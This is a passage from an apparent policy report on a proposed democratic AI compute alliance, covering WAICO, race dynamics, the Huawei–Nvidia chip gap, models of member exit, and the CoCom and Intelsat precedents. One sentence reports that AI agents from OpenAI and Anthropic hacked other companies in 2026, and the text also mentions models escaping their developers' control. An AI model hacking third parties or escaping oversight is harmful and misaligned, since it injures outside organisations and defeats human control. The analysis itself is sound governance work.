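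The evidence on whether democracies can trust each other is mixed. Political scientists have long observed that democracies rarely fight each other, though they disagree about why. That record offers some comfort to a country that puts its military AI on a partner's servers. But democracies still use economic pressure on each other. The United States cut off Britain and Japan in June, and it is threatening to impose its own controls on Dutch machines.

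### Ryan's reply to Amodei

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, published by the Toda Peace Institute days after Amodei's essay appeared, Ryan (2026) welcomed the essay's proposals for domestic regulation but criticised its international plan. Ryan first objects that the dangers Amodei describes would not stop at the coalition's borders. A biological weapon made with a model's help, or a system that escaped human control, would threaten people whatever their government's allegiance.

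Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is proportional to computing power, and alliance members hold 80 percent of that power. If the alliance's rules cut the risk from members' systems by four-fifths, the total risk falls by 64 percent. More than half of the remaining risk comes from outsiders, and no rule inside the alliance can reduce that part. But outsiders would have to become more than four times as dangerous to cancel the gain.

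Ryan's objection is stronger for biological misuse, because that risk does not grow in proportion to computing power. One poorly guarded model might be enough, even in a country with very few chips.

The second objection is that inspectors need to see the places where the risks arise, including places the alliance's members do not trust. Ryan points out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections covered rivals as well as friends. Ryan also raises the best counter-argument, that governments have failed to agree on such checks for biological weapons. After a decade of negotiations, the United States rejected a draft verification agreement in 2001. Ryan concludes that governments should start designing checks for AI early.

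The nuclear precedent supports Amodei more than Ryan acknowledges. NATO and the nuclear treaty coexisted for decades, so a closed alliance need not prevent a wider agreement. Most countries also joined the treaty on unequal terms, which recognised five nuclear powers and gave the others access to civilian technology. States accepted inspections partly because they got something in return. A United Nations process would have little to offer China for opening its laboratories, but an alliance that controlled chips might have more.

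Ryan's remaining objection is that the rules would lack legitimacy, since states that had no part in writing them have little reason to obey them. Amodei's essay mentions developing countries only as recipients of benefits, although weak health systems and cyberdefences leave many of them badly exposed. Okolo and Raji (2026) similarly complain in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that Western governments and companies often sideline these countries' priorities. Neither work measures whether having a say in the rules makes a government more likely to comply, but a state that gets neither chips nor a vote has very little reason to cooperate.

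Ryan proposes four steps. First, the UN General Assembly would start a process on verifying frontier AI. Second, the most exposed states would have a central role in setting standards for tests and reports. Third, arms control experts would design checks that could work between rivals. Fourth, a body with wider membership than any coalition would have authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them. The alliance could adopt the second step by itself, for instance by giving Kenya a seat on its testing committee before Kenya had bought any chips. The fourth step would require the United States to let outsiders block an American model, and Ryan does not explain why it would agree.

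### China's open door

China offers excluded states an alternative. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and a Chinese official said any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of the month.

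WAICO had 38 founding members by November, when China became the first to ratify the agreement. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said China was still working to bring the organization into operation, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026).

Before the signing, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a study by five researchers, four of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared the proposed body with 14 other AI agreements and institutions. The researchers recorded how each one admits members, such as by shared values, by region or without restriction. They also scored how strongly each emphasises certain principles and combined the scores into an index:

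orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The EU's AI Act scored −2, and the Global Partnership on AI, whose founders tied it to shared democratic values, scored −1. WAICO scored +2. The study concludes that no established global body is both open to every state and focused on sovereignty and development.

That gap is narrower than the study suggests. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which is also open to all, scores +1. That is as far from zero as the OECD principles, which the study places firmly on the rights-and-safety side. The researchers scored WAICO on its promises and did not test whether other people would give the same scores. They acknowledge that little of the organisation existed, and gave it one point out of five for having a charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership.

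Early evidence mostly supports the study's three predictions about WAICO. The first was that it would attract mainly developing countries, and 29 of its first 37 members are in Asia or Africa, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The second was that it would set no political condition for entry, and China's account of the agreement mentions none. The third was that its membership would overlap little with the Global Partnership's. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both, according to the membership list in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

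ANTARA, Indonesia's news agency, also lists Brazil and South Africa among the first signatories. Both are democracies that Freedom House rates Free, so they could pass a democratic entry test. Their membership of WAICO suggests that some democracies want things a shared form of government does not provide, such as help building their own AI industries and a part in making the rules. Brazil now needs American licences for advanced chips, which gives it another reason to avoid committing to one side.

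Open membership does not guarantee members much influence. SESEC questions whether WAICO will bring real pluralism or just spread Chinese-led standards, since most members have limited technical capacity. WAICO can admit anyone partly because it has not yet asked its members to do anything difficult. Statements about the organisation hardly mention human rights, according to Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website. They also contain nothing comparable to the inspections and model tests that a compute alliance would require.

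### Would a bloc make the race more dangerous?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a close race tempts democracies to neglect safety, and that a clear lead would reduce the temptation. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a model that supports part of this argument and shows what the argument leaves out.

In the model, developers compete to build the first powerful AI, and taking more care slows them down. Suppose there are two developers, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader's level of safety, s, is the chance that its system works without disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much each side minds the other winning, from 0, when it does not care who wins, to 1, when losing is as bad as a disaster.

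To overtake the leader, the follower must accept a safety level just below s − D. If it lets the leader win, it gets a result worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore cuts corners only if

s − D > (1 − e)s, or s > D/e

The leader can safely take a level of care equal to its lead divided by enmity (D/e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the level of care is 0.8. If an alliance increases the lead to 0.5 and enmity stays the same, care rises to 1. But if the alliance also doubles enmity to 1, care falls to 0.5, lower than before the alliance existed. An alliance makes the race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

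Amodei's plan could do both. It would deny chips to adversaries, which should increase the lead. But it also aims to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes, and it compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing modern soldiers. A Chinese leader who believed that comparison would find losing intolerable.

The early nuclear race shows that a country can neglect safety when it is trying to catch up with a rival. After the United States used atomic bombs in August 1945, Stalin made a Soviet bomb a top priority. The plutonium plant at Mayak, built in a hurry, dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, and one of its waste tanks exploded in 1957. The Soviet government hid the explosion for three decades, so the case also supports the argument that closed governments conceal accidents.

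Recent experience gives little reason to think that a national lead is enough to make companies careful. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other companies in the summer of 2026, despite the large American lead in computing power. The two developers were competing with each other as well as with China, and an alliance would not end the rivalry between them. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that extra competitors can make a race more dangerous. Binding safety rules for every developer in the alliance would address this problem more directly than a larger lead over China.

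It is also hard to tell how much a bloc would change China's behaviour. China has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014. Because it started years before the American controls of 2022, it would probably have sought its own chips anyway. A further support package worth up to $47.5 billion followed in 2024, but the timing does not prove that the controls caused it.

Chinese officials have mostly responded publicly by presenting their own project as the inclusive one. President Xi Jinping described WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At the same event, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies." Such speeches help China recruit members. They contain no offer to slow down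 or admit inspectors, so they are weak evidence that China would race less if democracies abandoned the alliance.

### Judging conduct and grading membership

Amodei's plan to admit less aligned states once they meet the coalition's standards amounts to a test of conduct. This has a clear advantage over an index because a government knows what it has to change. The United Arab Emirates, for example, could bar its security services from the alliance's data centres and let inspectors examine the customer records.

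Such a promise would be easy to evade. The government could move hospital work to the new chips and use its older ones for surveillance. Inspectors would have to look at what the security services did everywhere, and they would depend on journalists, defence lawyers and courts for much of their evidence. They could not get that evidence in a state that jails its journalists. A serious test of conduct would therefore require some of the freedoms that the indices measure, but not any particular system of elections.

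The alliance could also set different tests for different benefits, and apply the strictest where a mistake would do the most harm.

| Benefit | Entry test | India | United Arab Emirates | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods and accident warnings | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rented computing time | Inspected data centres; no service to embargoed users | If it passes inspection | If it passes inspection | No |
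| Frontier model weights, joint defence and votes | Independent courts and press; limits on surveillance | A panel would decide | Not without major reform | No |

This arrangement would let the alliance use Gulf electricity without giving Gulf rulers a vote or a copy of its best models. It would also avoid a ruling on whether India is a democracy, though India's surveillance would still face scrutiny. India might still resent a lower grade, as it did under the diffusion rule. Published conditions and a right of appeal would make the grade easier to accept, especially if the panel applied the same conditions to the United States.

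The alliance has to be selective in how it cooperates with outsiders on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that a race can become more dangerous when competitors know more about each other's capabilities, because a developer that sees a close rival has more reason to hurry. The alliance therefore has reason to share accident reports and testing methods before details of what the newest models can do. The finding also complicates Ryan's plan, since inspectors who verify a rival's safety will learn something about its progress.

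Governments have made this kind of limited agreement before. In September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, they adopted a convention that requires states to give other countries early warning of nuclear accidents that could affect them. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined, although none of them trusted the others with its weapons. A similar convention for AI could require warning when a model escapes its developer's control or when someone steals the weights of a dangerous model. Members would not have to pass an entry test or share chips, and the alliance could propose the convention to China before settling which of its own applicants count as democracies.

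## Would the alliance hold together if its hardware advantage shrank?

A member has less reason to keep the alliance's rules once it can get equally good computing power elsewhere. Chinese chips are unlikely to give it that choice soon, because American and allied companies make far more AI chips and much better ones. But the alliance can lose the benefit of this hardware advantage sooner if its own suppliers sell to outsiders, or if better algorithms let outsiders do more with the chips they have.

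### The gap in late 2026

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated China's production of AI chips at 1 to 4 percent of American production in 2025 and expected 1 to 2 percent in 2026. Epoch AI more recently estimated the output of the leading company on each side, Huawei and Nvidia, in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022.

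| Estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Combined power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of the best chip, in trillions of low-precision operations a second | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Approximate price of that chip | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch's range. The gap between China and the United States is probably at least as large, because Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's domestically produced AI computing power, by Epoch's estimate, while Nvidia supplies only a little over 60 percent of the world's.

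Memory is now the main limit on Huawei's chip output. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked layers and feeds data to the processor very quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories. If Huawei had no other source, its output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

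Huawei's chips are also falling further behind Nvidia's. Nvidia's best chip is about seven times as fast as Huawei's, and Epoch expects that ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027. An earlier comparison, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, predicted almost the same ratio.

Huawei is more competitive for running finished models than for training new ones. Running a model often depends less on a chip's computing speed than on how fast it can read its memory, and at the prices in the table, the two companies offer about the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei has been exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, and its next chip should go on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). For now, Huawei has few chips to spare for those markets.

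### Better rival chips

Huawei's main plan for catching up is to stack layers of processing circuits, which it calls LogicFolding. It is trying this on phone chips first, and the first AI chip to use it should arrive in 2030. Nvidia plans to stack denser circuits two years earlier. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) accounted for a faster schedule that Huawei announced in September and still expected the company to remain about four years behind until 2030. The alliance would probably have years of warning before its hardware advantage shrank.

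The alliance's hardware advantage could shrink sooner if an important supplier left. Epoch calculated what would happen if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories could provide in 2028. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible, since the memory would cost more than $40 billion. But South Korean companies make that much memory, and the prospect of $40 billion in sales could tempt them to supply Huawei if South Korea left the alliance and stopped enforcing the export controls. American export law would still cover memory made with American technology.

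### Sales to outsiders

The United States has already licensed sales that could narrow the gap much sooner. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Nvidia's H200, the best-known chip on offer, is about as fast as an H100. If the other chips are similar, the chips licensed in those six months have as much total computing power as those Huawei will make in 2026.

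Many of these chips never reached a Chinese data centre. The records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026), and Li found that deliveries were still negligible in July (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter ending 25 October before it stopped shipping. Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, leaving around 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

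China's import policy did more to preserve the American lead than American licensing did. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The Netherlands could fairly ask why ASML should give up Chinese customers while Nvidia gains them. If Beijing allowed the imports, the chips in Hong Kong alone would add the equivalent of about two-thirds of Huawei's annual output.

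### Better algorithms

Algorithms affect how many chips a developer needs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. About 29,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. Huawei's 2026 chip output would be enough, on paper, for 30 such training runs at once.

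A developer needs good software and the right methods as well as chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The disclosure weakens any agreement that relies on watching the largest data centres. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that clusters too small for inspectors to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models, if they are not already. Another user replied that the word "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more than 10^26 operations.

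The number of chips needed for a given level of ability also keeps falling. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, cites an estimate that it halves every eight months. At that rate, a training run that takes 29,000 H100s today would take about 3,600 in two years, which would fit in 450 servers. The estimate predates the faster progress of 2026, so the number may now be falling faster.

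Leading developers also benefit from better algorithms, perhaps more than their followers do. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help a great deal in large training runs but little in small ones. The best models could therefore pull further ahead even as the previous best become cheap.

A smaller hardware advantage would divide the members. An army that wants the strongest cyberdefence would need the alliance as much as ever, but a tax office could manage with an older or freely available model. Freely available models have sometimes caught up quickly with leading ones. DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and was released a little more than four months later.

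### When leaving starts to pay

A member repeats the comparison it made when it joined, with new numbers each year. Suppose its hardware benefits are worth 10 at the start and fall by 20 percent a year. The obligations cost it 5 a year, and it has no outside option. If other benefits, such as shared defence, are worth G, leaving pays once

10 × 0.8^t + G < 5

where t is the number of years since the start. The last three columns of the table give the member's yearly gain from staying.

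| Year | Hardware benefits | Other benefits worth 1 | Other benefits worth 3 | Other benefits worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 3.3 | **−0.7** | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 2.1 | −1.9 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 1.7 | −2.3 | **−0.3** | 1.7 |

If the alliance's benefits other than hardware are worth 1, a member becomes better off leaving in year 5. If they are worth 3, this happens in year 8. If they are worth 5 or more, it never happens, because those benefits at least equal the burden of the obligations even when the hardware is worth nothing.

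A member would leave sooner if a rival made it an offer. If China offered benefits worth 2, a state whose other benefits from membership are worth 3 would leave in year 5 instead of year 8. Some departures could also cause others. Suppose each member's other benefits are worth 3 with full membership and fall by 0.5 whenever a state leaves. If four states with unusually burdensome obligations left early, those benefits would fall to 1 for the remaining members, who would then also leave in year 5.

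The 20 percent is only an illustration, and the size of the lead doesn't predict the true figure well. Epoch expects the ratio between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese memory alone to fall from about 200 in 2026 to about 100 in 2028. Members would hardly notice, since Huawei would still have little to sell them, and one good free model could matter more to them than this change.

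### Why states leave international organisations

States rarely withdraw from international organisations. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, in *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945, or roughly three a year. They found that states were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, when others had already left, and when the organisation had few democratic members. Nationalism was not a main cause.

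The last finding is mildly encouraging for a democratic alliance, but the second supports the worry that exits could spread. These findings are correlations, though, and few of the organisations asked their members for anything as costly as giving up chip sales.

A state can also keep its seat and stop cooperating. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray classified international economic organisations by how active they were. About half were fully "alive", and nearly 40 percent were "zombies", which kept operating but made little progress towards their goals. A compute alliance could end up the same way if members kept collecting chips while their licensing offices stopped refusing exports. Its inspectors' reports would therefore be a better sign of whether it was working than its membership list.

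### CoCom

The United States and its allies set up CoCom in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc, and soon from China. It had no treaty, and changes to its lists of restricted goods needed unanimous consent. By the end it had 17 members, and none had left in more than 40 years, even though membership mostly meant giving up sales. France stayed even when it pulled out of NATO's military command in 1966.

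The members had strong reasons besides trade to cooperate. They feared the Soviet Union, and most relied on American protection. In the early years many also received American aid. Under a 1951 law, countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc could lose that aid, but presidents kept granting exceptions, which weakened the threat.

CoCom also stayed together by asking less of its members. They cut the embargo lists sharply in 1954, after the Korean War. In 1957 Britain stopped applying stricter controls to China than to the Soviet Union, and most of the others followed, though the United States kept its full embargo on China until 1971. Governments could also request exceptions for particular sales. Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) describes how the United States, long the strictest member, became the heaviest user of these exceptions in the 1970s.

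CoCom had no penalties of its own, but the United States could punish violators by restricting access to its market. In the early 1980s, the Norwegian company Kongsberg and a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. After the sale became public, Congress barred imports from the offending companies for three years, and Japan tightened its controls.

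CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The Soviet computer industry had been falling further behind the West's for years, so the members still had a large technological lead when they lost their common enemy and disbanded. In the model's terms, hardware had never been their main reason to stay.

### Intelsat

Intelsat is the opposite case, because its members joined mainly for the technology. Governments founded it in 1964 to run communications satellites, and the United States held 61 percent of the initial investment through a company called Comsat. Members later invested in proportion to their use of the system. They also had to consult Intelsat before setting up a separate international satellite system, to ensure that the new system would not do Intelsat significant economic harm.

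Intelsat's near-monopoly did not last. European and Arab members built regional systems. In 1984 President Reagan decided that private American competitors would serve the national interest, so the United States, Intelsat's main supplier, helped to open the market. A fibre-optic cable began carrying calls across the Atlantic in 1988.

Yet Intelsat's membership grew from about 80 states in the early 1970s to more than 140 in 2001. Staying cost little, members owned a share of a profitable business, and many poor countries had few other international communications links. In 2001 the members turned Intelsat into a private company, leaving a small intergovernmental body to protect service to countries that depended on Intelsat.

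Intelsat's record suggests that members will tolerate a shrinking advantage if membership is cheap. But Intelsat had no expensive safety rules, so its record provides little evidence about whether members would keep paying to follow them.

### The temptation to loosen the rules

In the model, cutting the burden of obligations from 5 to 3 has the same effect as adding benefits worth 2. With either change, a member with other benefits worth 1 leaves in year 8 instead of year 5. But extra benefits cost the founders money, while weaker rules have no downside for them at first. A government that threatened to leave could therefore expect the founders to offer lighter testing before cash.

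It often made sense for CoCom to loosen its export controls, because its lists had come to include goods that the Soviet Union could make or buy elsewhere. The same reasoning doesn't apply to safety rules, because if better algorithms have eroded the hardware advantage, more groups can build dangerous models. Members then need testing and incident reports more, but have less reason to accept them.

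The treaty could protect the safety rules by separating them from the export lists. An item could drop off the export list automatically once outsiders can buy an equivalent in quantity. Testing, security and reporting rules would change only if an independent technical body found that the new rules would control the danger at least as well. A state that gave up its share of the chips could stay in the safety part of the agreement, with access to warnings and testing centres.

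Testing duties that began at 10^26 operations, Belfield's suggested starting point, would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the discussion but warns that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing the limit. Loss could still serve, alongside training computation, as a trigger for notifying inspectors.

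### Giving members other reasons to stay

Requiring members to forfeit a deposit if they leave would make leaving more expensive, much as Leicht proposes for a partnership without the United States, but it can also deter applicants. Suppose each member puts 40 into a fund that pays it 5 percent a year but keeps the 40 if it leaves. The yearly payment of 2 would keep a member with other benefits worth 1 in the alliance until year 8. It would then leave and lose the 40, which is more than its total gain from membership had ever been (at most 14), so a government that foresaw this would not join.

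A small deposit with a fixed return date works better. The same member would lose about 4 in total by staying through years 5, 6 and 7. A deposit of 5, returned at a review in year 8, would therefore be enough to keep it in the alliance until then, and joining would still be worthwhile.

Shared defence could provide a more lasting reason to stay, but only if members would lose it by leaving. Most of the likely members already have American protection through NATO or other treaties, so another promise to defend them would add little. Joint cyberdefence would add more, because the alliance could give members early warning of attacks and help with repairs, which would be useful even if every country had good chips. The alliance should still warn former members of the worst attacks, because hackers could use those countries' networks to reach everyone else.

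Market access could reward safety directly. If members accepted each other's safety test results, a developer could test a model once and sell it in every member country. If a member left, or its tests became too lax, its companies would lose that recognition. The benefit would grow with the number of members and would not depend on who made the chips. It would be greatest for states with their own AI companies, so a country that only buys models would need another incentive.

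Regular renegotiation would let the terms change before members start to leave. Intelsat's founders signed interim agreements in 1964. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited any one member to 40 percent of the votes on the governing board and began to move management from Comsat, an American company, to an international staff. The United States remained a member even though it had lost its dominant position.

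In the model, a review in year 4 would come just in time for a member whose other benefits are worth 1. Reviews also give every member a date on which to threaten to leave. The existing safety rules should therefore remain in force if the review talks fail, so that a member cannot get weaker rules just by refusing to agree.

### If the lead grows

The American lead could also widen. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence for this finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several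 plausible interpretations.

A growing lead would give members more to lose by leaving. If hardware benefits in the model rose by 20 percent a year, they would be worth about 25 in year 5. But the United States could then demand far more than 5 in return before anyone left. It would also need its partners less, except for their electricity, sites and specialised equipment, and might decide that its obligations outweighed the benefits of the alliance.

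Members might not even share in the gains. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If American companies used their extra chips mainly to build and run such models in-house, the American lead would grow while allies' access stayed the same. An alliance could guard against this by promising members a percentage of each year's new computing capacity rather than a fixed number of chips, which would be worth less to them every year.
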